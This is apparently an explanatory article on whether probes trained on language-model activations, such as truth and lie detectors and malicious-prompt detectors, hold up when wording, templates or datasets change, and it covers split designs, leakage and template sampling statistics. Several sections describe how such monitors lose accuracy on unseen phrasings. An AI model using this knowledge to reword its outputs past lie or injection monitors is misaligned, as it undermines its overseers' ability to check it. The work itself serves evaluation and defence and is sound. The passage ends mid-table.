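# Testing whether probes survive rewording: held-out templates and paraphrase consistency

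## Probes, prompt templates and surface invariance

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. They feed the model texts whose label they already know, such as true and false statements, record the numbers the model computes as it processes them, and fit a simple rule that predicts the label from those numbers. If the rule also predicts the label for new texts, the model's internals carry information about the label. Researchers have built probes to flag false statements, wrong medical answers and lies.

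The training texts usually share a handful of fixed wordings. A probe trained on a thousand sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y" may have learned something about truth, or only something about sentences of that form. Two tests are meant to distinguish these possibilities. One scores the probe on wordings absent from its training data, and the other checks whether the probe gives one fact the same score when only the wording changes.

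### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, using that vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. The vectors after a given layer are called the activations at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A sentence of eight tokens therefore produces 256 vectors, or about a million numbers.

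A probe typically reads one of those vectors, so its builder must choose a token position and a layer. The usual position is the last token, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and so only the last vector can reflect the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, also use the last token, which is a full stop in all their statements. The right layer is less obvious. They trained a separate probe at every layer and found that simple facts about cities became readable in early layers, but the correctness of sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" only in much later ones.

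### Two ways to train a linear probe

Let h be the activation vector for a text and y its label, 1 for true and 0 for false. A linear probe has one weight for each number in h, collected in a vector w, and a constant b:

score(h) = w · h + b

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". The points with score zero form a flat surface in activation space, and w points at right angles to it. Papers such as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) call w the "truth direction".

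Logistic regression is the commonest way to find w. It squeezes the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and then searches for the w and b that make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

A text adds little to the training loss when the probe gives its correct label a high probability, and a lot when the probe is confidently wrong. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights. They need one because, with 4,096 weights and only about a thousand texts, many different vectors w separate the training set perfectly, and the data alone do not determine which one the procedure returns.

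The other recipe involves no search. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced it under the name mass-mean probing. Average the activations of the true statements to get μ₁, average those of the false statements to get μ₀, and set

w = μ₁ − μ₀, b = −w · (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

The constant puts the zero point halfway between the two averages. This crude method works about as well as logistic regression. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, compared the two on medical questions in four writing styles. They performed nearly equally on average, but the difference of means did better on the shorthand of clinical notes, the style furthest from ordinary prose.

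Neither recipe has any access to the concept of truth. Both respond to whatever differs between the two piles of training text.

### Ranking and threshold

Two common measures of a probe's performance are accuracy at a threshold and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy at a threshold is the share of texts that fall on the correct side of a fixed cutoff. The cutoff may be a probability of 0.5 or a value chosen for the task. For example, the lie detectors in *Did you lie?* (2026) use the cutoff at which the probe flags 1% of ordinary completions. AUROC needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly drawn true text scores higher than a randomly drawn false one, so 1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

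Rewording can make accuracy and AUROC disagree. Suppose a probe classifies statements that score above zero as true, and it scores two true statements 1 and 2 and two false ones −1 and −2. Accuracy is 100% and AUROC is 1. Now suppose that rewording all four adds 5 to every score, so the true statements score 6 and 7 and the false ones 4 and 3. AUROC is still 1, because both true statements still score higher than both false ones, but accuracy falls to 50%, because the probe now classifies all four as true.

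Pooling all eight scores into a single AUROC lowers the value to 0.75, because the reworded false statements outrank the original true ones. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a real case in which a non-linear probe's AUROC averaged 0.844 when computed separately on each held-out dataset, but was 0.747 when computed on the pooled datasets.

Mishra and colleagues show how far the best cutoff can move. They took 500 exam questions, paired each with its correct answer and with a wrong one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles. They trained probes on the textbook style of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles. For Llama-3-8B the results were:

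| Style of the test texts | AUROC | Accuracy at cutoff 0.5 | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (training style) | 0.81 | 74% | 0.64 |
| Patient's own words | 0.73 | 65% | 0.97 |
| Clinical note | 0.68 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 63% | 0.04 |

They picked the best cutoff for each style on its 200 test texts, so the exact values are noisy. Still, no cutoff between 0.97 and 0.04 would be a useful compromise. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, a 2026 audit of fake-news classifiers that work on text rather than activations, describes the practical consequence. On unfamiliar topics, the classifiers kept much of their ranking ability, but their fixed decision rule was unusable without recalibration on data that a real deployment would not have.

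### Items, templates, formats and paraphrases

An item is the content to be judged, independent of its wording. The example here is the claim that Paris is in France, which has the label "true". A template is a fixed wording with slots, such as "The city of ___ is in ___." Filling the slots with "Paris" and "France" gives one text for this item, while "Dortmund" and "Germany" give a different item in the same template. A format is the larger layout, such as a bare statement, a question with an answer, a multiple-choice entry, or a chat message. A paraphrase rewords an item but keeps its meaning and label.

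| Wording | True item | False item |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | The city of Paris is in France. | The city of Paris is in Spain. |
| Paraphrase of it | Paris is a French city. | Paris is a Spanish city. |
| Question with answer | Is the city of Paris in France? Yes. | Is the city of Paris in Spain? Yes. |
| Multiple choice | Where is Paris? (A) Spain (B) France. Answer: B | Where is Paris? (A) Spain (B) France. Answer: A |

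A question on its own is neither true nor false, so the last two rows need an answer before the label can apply. Changing the format can also change which token the probe reads. One of the templates in Poulis and colleagues puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, so the last token is a colon instead of the full stop that ends the bare statement. They checked whether this mattered by replacing the colon with a full stop, and their findings held at the layers where truth becomes readable.

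Negation does not count as paraphrase. "The city of Paris is not in France" uses nearly the same words as "The city of Paris is in France" but has the opposite label.

### What surface invariance claims

Fix a set T of wordings, and write score(item, t) for the probe's score when wording t carries the item. The probe is surface-invariant over T if, for every item and for all t and t′ in T,

score(item, t) ≈ score(item, t′)

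A natural way to judge whether a probe's scores for two paraphrases are "about equal" is to compare the difference with the gap between its scores for true and false items. A shift of 0.3 matters little if the two classes are ten points apart, but a lot if they are half a point apart. There are several ways to turn this comparison into a single measure of consistency, and they don't all give high scores to the same behaviour.

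A claim that a probe is invariant to wording is always relative to a set of wordings T, because nobody can list and check every possible wording. Poulis and colleagues trained separate probes on the same statements under several instructions, such as one that asks whether the statement is correct and one that asks for "TRUE or FALSE". The resulting truth directions were closely aligned with each other, but for simple factual claims they were almost at right angles to the direction from the bare statements, which had no instruction. Similar directions are only indirect evidence of similar scores, so the researchers' direct test is also relevant. When they applied the bare-statement probes to activations from the "Is the following correct?" template, performance on simple facts dropped sharply at certain layers. A probe might therefore pass as invariant over a set of instructions but fail once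 the set includes the bare statement.

Invariance is different from accuracy. A probe that outputs 0.7 for every text is perfectly invariant but useless. Good accuracy under each of several wordings does not establish invariance, especially if each wording had its own probe. *Did you lie?* tests a detector that asks the model a follow-up question about its last message and reads the activation at the yes-or-no answer. It tries three phrasings of that question and reports median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. These results are reassuring about the method, but a new probe was trained for each phrasing, so they don't show whether one frozen probe, used without retraining, would score the same message alike under all three. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting results for one frozen direction across all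 conditions alongside those for the refitted probes.

Invariance also does not show that the model uses the direction when it produces an answer, because activations can contain information that does not affect anything downstream. To test for use, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the activations along w and checking whether the output changes. *The Geometry of Truth* presents causal evidence in addition to its probing experiments.

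When a probe fails on reworded statements, the cause may be the model's representation rather than the probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered text. Separation between true and false still got worse as the text became less like what the model had probably seen in pre-training. Because these probes were trained on the new wording, overfitting to an old template can't explain the decline, which came from a weakening in the model's own representation.

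Concern about templates arose partly from work on unsupervised truth probes, which learn without labels, for instance by looking for a direction along which a statement and its opposite get probabilities that add up to one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found that these probes' accuracy changed when the prompt told the model to take questions literally or introduced a careful "Professor Smith". Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tested the original prompt and both variants on another model. The unsupervised method scored 0.66, 0.73 and 0.76, while logistic regression with labels scored 0.81 each time.

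Labels do not solve the problem, despite that steady 0.81. Laurito and colleagues trained a new probe for each prompt, so their result does not show whether a single probe works across prompts. The supervised probes of Poulis and colleagues performed worse when trained on one template and tested on another.

### Why a random split misses the problem

The standard check on any classifier is to train it on a random portion of the data and test it on the rest. This can reveal whether the classifier has memorised individual texts, but not whether it relies on their wording, as a small invented dataset shows.

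Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 statements about cities, half of them true. Of the true statements, 95% are written as "The city of X is in Y", and 95% of the false ones are written as "X is a city in Y". A probe that responds only to the template and labels every statement in the first template true gets 475 true and 475 false statements right, an accuracy of 95%. A probe that tracks truth and is right 95% of the time in either template has the same accuracy on this dataset.

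| Test set | Probe that reads the template | Probe that reads truth |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of the same data | 95% | 95% |
| New statements, template chosen by coin flip | 50% | 95% |
| New statements, pairing of template and label reversed | 5% | 95% |

All 200 statements in the random test set are new to both probes. But because the split was random, template and label are as strongly linked in the test set as in the training data, so the first row doesn't distinguish the probes. The result is still 95% with other random seeds, or with ten times as much data collected in the same way.

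A real training procedure could easily land on the bad probe. Suppose, as a simplification, that each activation is the sum of a truth vector d (present when the statement is true), a template vector m (present in the first template) and some noise. The average true statement then contains d + 0.95m and the average false one 0.05m, so the difference of means is

w = d + 0.9m

If d and m are at right angles and have the same length, truth moves the score slightly more than the template does. Once m is about 5% longer than d, the template moves the score more, and apart from the noise the probe sorts statements by template alone. The m term would cancel out if the templates were balanced across the labels.

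Balance does not help when the whole dataset uses a single template, because the test set then contains no other wording on which the probe could fail. The city statements of Poulis and colleagues come close to this case. They trained probes on 1,116 statements in one template and tested them on 478 more, and AUROC was nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they ranked almost all the false statements above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers did much better. Negation changes more than the wording, but the example shows that layers with nearly the same results on the ordinary test set canperform very differently on other statements.

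Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap between whole datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe scored 82% on TruthfulQA's test split and averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Those datasets differ from TruthfulQA in subject, task and phrasing, so the result doesn't show how much of the 28-point drop comes from wording. Measuring that requires a test that changes only the wording.

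## Holding out templates: the designs and their statistics

How much a test can show about wording depends on how researchers split their texts between training and testing. Each kind of split makes some part of a test text new to the probe, but the probe can still use the rest, which is familiar from training.

### Six ways to divide the texts

For example, writing each of 200 items in 10 templates gives 2,000 texts. The table lists six splits of these texts, roughly from loosest to strictest.

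| Split | What is new at test time | Shortcut it exposes | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Only the pairing of item and template | Memorising single texts | Memorising items, reading template cues |
| Item-grouped | Items | Memorising items | Reading template cues |
| Held-out-template | Templates | Cues peculiar to the training templates | Memorising items |
| Crossed | Items and templates | Both of the above | Cues common to all ten templates |
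| Held-out-format | The layout, such as multiple choice | Cues tied to one layout, such as its last token | Cues in the items, such as their topics |
| Held-out-dataset | The source, with its items and usually its wording and subject | Anything peculiar to one source | Cues that several sources share |

A random split is a weak test on this grid because the same claims appear in both the training and test sets. If 20% of the texts go into the test set and one of them is "Paris is a French city", then on average about seven of the nine texts that state the same claim in other templates are in the training set. A probe can do well by recognising the claim, and the pairing of "Paris" and "France" is enough for this if the two occur together only in true statements.

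An item-grouped split removes this help by putting all ten versions of an item on the same side. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, applied one to error detection. They gave language models arithmetic problems of two to four steps, replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one in some copies, and trained a probe to detect the wrong answer from the activations. They tested four models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of five set-ups. Under ordinary five-fold cross-validation (train on four fifths of the texts, test on the remaining fifth, and rotate), the AUROC was between 0.991 and 0.997. When they kept all versions of a problem in one fold, it was between 0.992 and 0.998, and it changed by no more than 0.003 in any set-up.

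This result is evidence against memorised problems. The paper also treats it as evidence against memorised templates, which it does not support. All 500 problems come from twelve template functions, pieces of code that insert numbers into a fixed text, so each function produces about 42 problems. Holding out a fifth of the problems at random leaves about 33 from each function in the training set, so every wording in the test set also appears in training. A second control trains the probe on four of the five types of error and tests it on the fifth. Every AUROC there stayed above 0.91, which is good evidence that the probe learned more than the look of one kind of mistake, such as an answer ten times too large. But this control uses the same twelve wordings for training and testing, so it does not test for memorised templates either.

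Training on eleven functions and testing on the twelfth would hold out wording here, but each function belongs to one branch of arithmetic, such as percentages or geometry, so a drop in probe performance could come from either the new branch or the new wording. Writing every item in every template avoids this problem, which is common in ready-made datasets.

A held-out-template split has the opposite gap. The templates are new, but the probe may have been trained on the same items, and recognising them can help it classify texts with unfamiliar wording. The crossed split makes both new, but it still misses any cue that all ten templates share. If the false claims in the dataset name more obscure countries than the true ones, that cue runs through all 2,000 texts, and no way of splitting them will expose it. How much the test templates should differ from the training ones is a separate design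 choice.

Held-out-format and held-out-dataset splits are stricter in that they change more, but their results are harder to interpret. For example, moving from bare statements to multiple choice changes the wording, the length and the token the probe reads all at once.

### Items by wordings

Four of the six splits fill the four cells of a small table.

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
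| **Old item** | Random split | Held-out-template split |
| **New item** | Item-grouped split | Crossed split |

"Old item, old wording" here means a text the probe did not train on, though it saw the item in other templates and the template with other items. Papers often report this cell and the "new item, new wording" cell, and attribute the difference to wording. That does not work because the item changes too, as two invented probes show.

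| AUROC | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Old item, old wording | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Old item, new wording | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| New item, old wording | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| New item, new wording | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both probes fall from 0.99 to 0.70. Probe A does well on new items in familiar wording but loses 0.27 when the wording changes. Probe B has mostly memorised its training items, so it already does poorly on new items in the old wording and loses another 0.02 when the wording changes. Only the third row distinguishes the two probes. The second row is of little use because memorised items raise both probes' scores, which makes Probe A look almost unaffected by rewording.

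The drop in score due to new wording is therefore the difference between the two cells in the bottom row of the grid. The same test items can appear in both cells, so an unusually hard batch of items lowers both scores and mostly cancels out. Poulis and colleagues made the right comparison, between their probes' scores under an added instruction and the scores on the probes' own test set. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which trains language models to cope with varied prompts, only partly follows this design. Its validation set holds new examples in the training templates, which is the "new item, old wording" cell. But its test set consists of new tasks with their own templates, so the gap between the two sets mixes a change of task with a change of wording.

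One striking failure under paraphrase comes from an experiment that lacks the crucial test condition. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then trained a probe to distinguish the two versions by their activations. In cross-validation, the best layer reached an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in every model. The direction learned from the original questions was also tested on held-out questions reworded by substituting words, changing the sentence structure, or translating into another language and back. With 106 texts for each type of rewording, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

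Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on surface phrasing. However, the results contain no score for the same held-out questions in their original wording, so the drop could reflect the new questions as well as the new wording. The nearest substitute comes from the main experiment, where keeping each question within one fold lowered the AUROC by at most 0.0192, and the probe did well on new questions in the old wording. But the paper notes that the fine-tuned models in the paraphrase test may have had a different training configuration, because the original computing environment was lost, so the substitute score may belong to different models.

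Several results make it doubtful that wording is the cause. The three scores for any one model are within 0.02 of one another, although the three methods should change a question by different amounts. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also scored 0.993 or higher in four of the five models on MMLU, a set of exam questions whose phrasing differs from TruthfulQA's by more than a few synonyms. In a separate control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned pairs of models on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could still tell the two models in each pair apart with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. So fine-tuning leaves a recognisable trace of its own. A probe that had learned the trace of one pair would succeed on MMLU questions run through that pair and fail on any text run through another pair, reworded or not.

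This is a conjecture, and one more run would test it by giving the 106 questions in their original wording to the same models that received the paraphrases. A score near 1 would mean that the paraphrasing caused the drop, while a score near 0.55 would mean that it had little to do with it. Until someone reports that score, we don't know why a near-perfect score failed to carry over to a new test.

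### A crossed test with 200 items and 10 templates

The following procedure fills all four cells using 100 cities. Each city has one true and one false claim about its country, which gives 200 items.

1. Write every item in every template. Each template then carries the same 100 true and 100 false claims, so the choice of template cannot predict the label.
2. Divide the cities into five groups of 20. Both claims about a city stay in the same group, which puts 40 items in each.
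3. Hold out one template and one group. The other 160 items and nine templates form a training block of 1,440 texts. Set a random tenth of the block (144 texts) aside and keep 1,296 for training.
4. Choose the layer, the penalty on large weights and the cutoff within those 1,296 texts. To do this, hold out one of the nine templates and one of the four remaining groups, train on the rest, and score the texts that combine the two. Do this for each of the nine templates in turn, pick the settings with the best average, and train the final probe on all 1,296 texts.
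5. Score the four cells. The 144 texts from step 3 are old items in old wordings. The 160 training items in the held-out template are old items in a new wording. The 40 held-out items give 360 texts in old wordings and 40 texts in the new one.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every pairing of a template with a group, which makes 50 rounds. Each of the 2,000 texts then has exactly one score from a probe that had met neither its item nor its template.
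7. Compute the AUROC within each round, separately for each template, because scores from different probes or templates may sit on different scales. Average over the five groups to get one number per template and cell.

Holding out each template once in this way is called leave-one-template-out testing. It produces ten "new item, new wording" scores, one per template. The spread among them matters as much as their mean, because a probe that scores 0.85 on every template behaves differently from one that scores 0.95 on nine and fails on the tenth.

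The grid also gives a finer measure of how much an unfamiliar template lowers a probe's score. A low score on the template "X is a French city" does not show that its newness is the cause, because some wordings may be harder for any probe, as typos and unusual word orders were in the study by Haller and colleagues. But in the nine rounds that hold out a different template, probes that did train on this one also score the same 40 held-out items in it. All ten probes learned from nine templates and none saw these items, so the difference in AUROC between the probe that did not train on this template and the nine that did measures the effect of not having seen it.

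Step 4 takes the most computation. With 32 layers and five penalty strengths, the inner search takes 32 × 5 × 9 fits per round and 72,000 in total, or about 20 hours at one second each. A researcher who fixes the layer and penalty beforehand, from an earlier paper or a separate dataset, needs only 50 fits.

### How information leaks across the split

The most common leak is an item that appears under one template in training and under another in the test set. Related items cause a subtler leak. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" are different items, but training on the first makes a probe more likely to label the second correctly, because it may have learned to give one label to Paris with France and the other to Paris with anything else. Step 2 therefore groups by city, not by claim.

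Distinct texts can also produce the same activations. Zolfaghari averaged the activations over all tokens of a text, and some short or formulaic answers produced vectors that were identical to the last bit. Random folds put copies of these vectors in both the training and test sets, so the probe could be tested on vectors it had already seen. The problem showed up as an AUROC close to 1 in a control that was meant to be uninformative. Keeping all copies of a vector in the same fold removed the overlap, but the corrected scores were still about 0.99 to 1.00, so the duplicates had not caused the high scores.

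Information about the test templates can also leak through the researcher's choices. Suppose 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 0.80 on unseen templates, and the measured accuracy of each varies around that with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 would measure about 0.86 on average. Someone who picks the layer on the test templates and then reports its score there would overstate its accuracy by about six points. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always upward. Goel and colleagues choose their best layer by the same cross-validated AUROC they report. Their AUROC of 0.99 leaves little room for inflation, but the practice does much more harm when scores are middling.

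The same goes for the penalty and the cutoff. The best cutoff can change a lot with the wording, as it did for Mishra and colleagues, and tuning it on each test template would hide this weakness. Even the means and variances used to standardize each activation value should come from the training texts.

Templates can also cause leakage when they change the question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* uses a public library of prompt templates, some of which turn an example into a different task. One of its test datasets, HellaSwag, tests everyday common sense, but some of the templates for it ask for the topic of the passage instead. Topic classification is among the training tasks, so such a template would put a familiar task into a test of unfamiliar ones. For a truth probe, the equivalent is a template like "The following claim is about ___", after which the last token may no longer have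 much to do with truth.

### Holding out whole datasets

Many probes are not trained on a grid of items and templates. Detectors of malicious prompts, for example, train on public datasets collected in different ways. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembles 18 such datasets with 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or document that the model has to process. The benign ones include ordinary questions and company emails.

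For the main test, Fomin trained a logistic-regression probe on all the datasets but one, scored it on the one left out, and went through the list. This is leave-one-dataset-out testing. On Llama-3.1-8B the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.997 on the datasets' official test splits, but 0.912 with the dataset held out. The gap was similar for Gemma-3-27B, at 8.0 points, and about twice as large for two small Qwen models, at 15.4 and 16.5. Six datasets have an official test split, which allows a comparison of accuracy one dataset at a time:

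| Dataset | Accuracy when training included this dataset | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The middle column serves as the "new item, old wording" cell, so the design has the baseline that the paraphrase test lacked. The match is imperfect because the two columns use different samples of prompts (27,728 and 10,114 for mosscap).

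One reason for the gap is that eleven of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two near-identical sets carry a single label, with six entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A probe that recognises which of these datasets a prompt came from can infer its label, and a classifier trained on the layer-31 activations identified the right dataset 89.1% of the time. Single-label datasets don't fully explain the gap, however. On five datasets that contain both labels, the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out accuracy still averaged 12.5 points. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and removing the directions that identify them, and none raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

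Single-label datasets also make scoring harder. A held-out dataset containing only attacks has no AUROC, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets. Each dataset's scores come from a different probe, trained without that dataset, and the best cutoff varied widely between probes. Some of the fall to 0.912 may therefore reflect shifts in scores between probes rather than a weaker ability to rank prompts from the same source. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses a neater design with 13 benchmarks. It scores each of the nine that contain attacks against one shared pool of benign prompts, so the prompts for each held-out benchmark can be ranked separately.

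Leaving out one dataset at a time can leave a closely related dataset in the training set. For this test, Fomin merged two datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, that place the same instruction about a secret password before every prompt. Otherwise, holding out one would have left that exact instruction in training. Fomin kept AdvBench and HarmBench, two lists of harmful requests, separate although their activations lie close together. Accuracy on the pair was 71.1% when each was held out alone and 44.6% when the whole category of harmful requests was held out. The 26.5-point gap is large, but it reflects the loss of every direct harmful request from training, not only the loss of the related dataset.

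Testing on a new dataset gives only indirect evidence about wording. The new dataset differs from the old ones in phrasing, length, subject, type of attack and layout, and the test combines the effects of all these differences in one number. This test is the better predictor of how a probe will do on strangers' text, but it is little help in explaining why the probe fails.

### Templates as a sample

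Suppose a probe scores 0.92, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.73 on four held-out templates, each tested on thousands of items. The mean of 0.82 is precise for these four templates because each was tested on so many items. But researchers usually want to make a claim about wordings in general, and they have a sample of only four wordings.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies it to the evaluation of language models. Suppose a psychologist finds that 1,000 people read a list of 20 nouns faster than a list of 20 verbs. The difference may be reliable for those 40 words and still come from a few odd verbs. Testing another 1,000 readers would not help, because they would read the same verbs. To conclude anything about nouns and verbs in general, the psychologist has to treat the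 words as a sample too. In a probe test, the templates correspond to the words and the items to the readers.

The calculation is short. Write s for the standard deviation of the probe's accuracy across templates and T for the number of held-out templates. The standard error of the mean accuracy is then about

s / √T

The four scores above have s of about 0.08. A 95% interval is the mean plus or minus the standard error times a multiplier, which is larger for small samples because they give a less certain estimate of s.

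| Held-out templates (T) | Standard error for s = 0.08 | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.040 | 3.18 | ±0.13 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 2.26 | ±0.06 |
| 16 | 0.020 | 2.13 | ±0.04 |
| 64 | 0.010 | 2.00 | ±0.02 |

With four templates, the probe's average accuracy over wordings of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.95. If one probe beats another by an average of three points across four templates, that is weak evidence that it is better, unless the lead holds on each template separately.

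More items barely help. The variance of the mean has three parts:

variance = σ²(templates) / T + σ²(items) / N + σ²(rest) / (T × N)

Here N is the number of items, and the three σ² values measure how much accuracy varies between templates, between items, and for reasons not due to either alone. Raising N shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. For four templates with a spread of 0.08 and an accuracy around 0.8, the standard error is at most 0.049 with 200 items and 0.040 with 20,000, so a hundredfold increase in items lowers it by less than 0.01. When the same few items appear under every template, s / √T underestimates the standard error. A batch of easy items then raises all the template scores together without adding to their spread, so the second term, for item variance, has to be added separately.

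The uncertainty in Fomin's results depends heavily on whether datasets or prompts count as the sample. Leave-one-dataset-out accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 42.8% for HarmBench to 99.6% for a set of benign questions. The 17 values average 80.6% with a standard deviation of about 16 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±8 points if the datasets are the sample, but about ±0.2 points if the 105,000 prompts are. Fomin's published interval for the pooled AUROC, from 0.911 to 0.915, treats prompts as the sample, so it describes how the probe would do on more prompts from the same sources. *Latent Undertow* repeated the design with 29 datasets. AUROC varied by about 0.0001 across ordinary folds, while the results with whole datasets held out varied widely, mostly according to which dataset was missing.

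Clark proposed a test statistic that counts both sources of variation, and the field later moved to mixed-effects models, regressions that estimate the variation between items and between wordings alongside the effect of interest. A popular but unreliable shortcut was to run one test across people and another across words, and to trust a result that passed both. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) simulated this procedure and found that it could still produce more false positives than the nominal rate. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same objection to it in brain imaging, where the pictures shown to volunteers are the neglected sample. For probes, separate significance tests over items and over templates therefore cannot replace a test over both.

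A fair objection is that researchers write their templates themselves rather than drawing them at random from all possible wordings. The interval therefore covers only other templates that the same person might have written in the same spirit. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also treats prompt variants as a random sample, but requires that they all measure the same thing, with the task, inserted content, answer format and scoring held constant. By that standard, ten rewordings of a bare statement can form one sample, but a mixture of seven bare statements and three multiple-choice layouts cannot. The average over such a mixture depends on how many of each format the researcher happened to write, so it is better to report the formats separately.

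In some applications, the objection works in the opposite direction. If a monitor always asks the model the same follow-up question and reads the activation at the answer, the wording of that question is fixed, so s / √T does not apply to it. The argument still applies in full to the text before the question, which varies.

Leave-one-template-out testing needs one more correction because any two of the ten probes share eight of their nine training templates. If the training templates as a group lead the probes to learn a poor rule, all ten scores fall. This shared error adds to the uncertainty of the mean score but does not show up in the spread of the scores. If the scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the true standard error of their mean is about 1.45 times the value that s / √10 gives. A single set of ten scores is not enough to estimate that correlation.

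Researchers can avoid the overlap by training one probe on some templates and testing it on the others. But with six templates for training and four for testing, the interval is again ±0.13, and the result describes only that probe, not the method that produced it. If someone intends to deploy the probe, its own performance is often what matters. Writing another dozen test templates also takes far less work than collecting new items.

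## Similar wordings and different formats as test templates

A dozen extra test templates are of little use if they are all near copies of the training ones. "The city of Paris lies in France" is technically a new template for a probe trained on "The city of Paris is in France", but it probably keeps any cue the probe relies on. A prompt that asks whether the statement is correct and ends in "Answer:" is a much harder test. A score on unseen templates is therefore hard to interpret without some measure of how much they differ from the training ones.

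### Five prompts for the same statements

Poulis and colleagues placed their statements in five prompts. The no-prompt version is the bare statement, and the other four put a question before the statement and "Answer:" after it.

| Name | Question before the statement |
|---|---|
| ask-correct | "Is the following correct?" |
| ask-t/f | "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" |
| ask-able | "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?" |
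| ask-arith | Like ask-able, but about whether a sum is correct |

They tested four models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family. The statements ranged from single facts about cities to sums with up to three operations and counting problems such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." For each prompt, task and layer they trained a probe, and they compared the resulting directions by the cosine of the angle between them:

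cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

A cosine of 1 means that two probes point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

The four prompts with a question gave closely aligned directions, but the bare statement gave a different one. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine between the bare direction and the other four was close to 0 for single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts. On sums and counting problems, the bare and instructed directions were more alike in the last layers.

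When the bare-statement probes were applied unchanged to the ask-correct prompt, their performance dropped sharply at certain layers on single facts and negated facts, and fell a lot throughout on counting problems. Sums held up better. Their largest loss was for one-operation sums at layer 12, where the probe reached only about 0.65 on its own test set. Checking a single layer could therefore have shown either a small loss or a severe one.

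The control experiments show which part of the prompt matters. The colon at the end hardly matters, but deleting "Answer:" altogether made a large difference: with only "Is the following correct?" before the statement, the directions were closely aligned with those from the bare statement. The researchers also kept "Answer:" but put an irrelevant sentence ("Green table running bright.") or a neutral one ("Read the following sentence.") in place of the question. Together, the controls fill a two-by-two table of alignment with the bare statement:

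| | Statement comes last | "Answer:" follows the statement |
|---|---|---|
| No question about truth | (the bare statement itself) | Low in most layers, but higher than with a question |
| "Is the following correct?" | High | Almost zero on simple facts |

Adding the question alone barely changes the direction, adding "Answer:" changes it somewhat, and adding both changes it most. This is plausibly because the probe reads the model at a different point in its processing. At the end of a bare statement, the model has just processed a claim, while after a question and "Answer:" it is about to output a verdict. All four instructed prompts share this ending and layout and differ only in wording, which may largely explain why their directions agree.

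### Shared words, embeddings and perplexity

The simplest measure of distance between two prompts is the share of words they have in common: the number of distinct words that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing ask-correct with the other prompts for the Paris item gives these values:

| Compared with ask-correct | Shared words | Direction of the probe |
|---|---|---|
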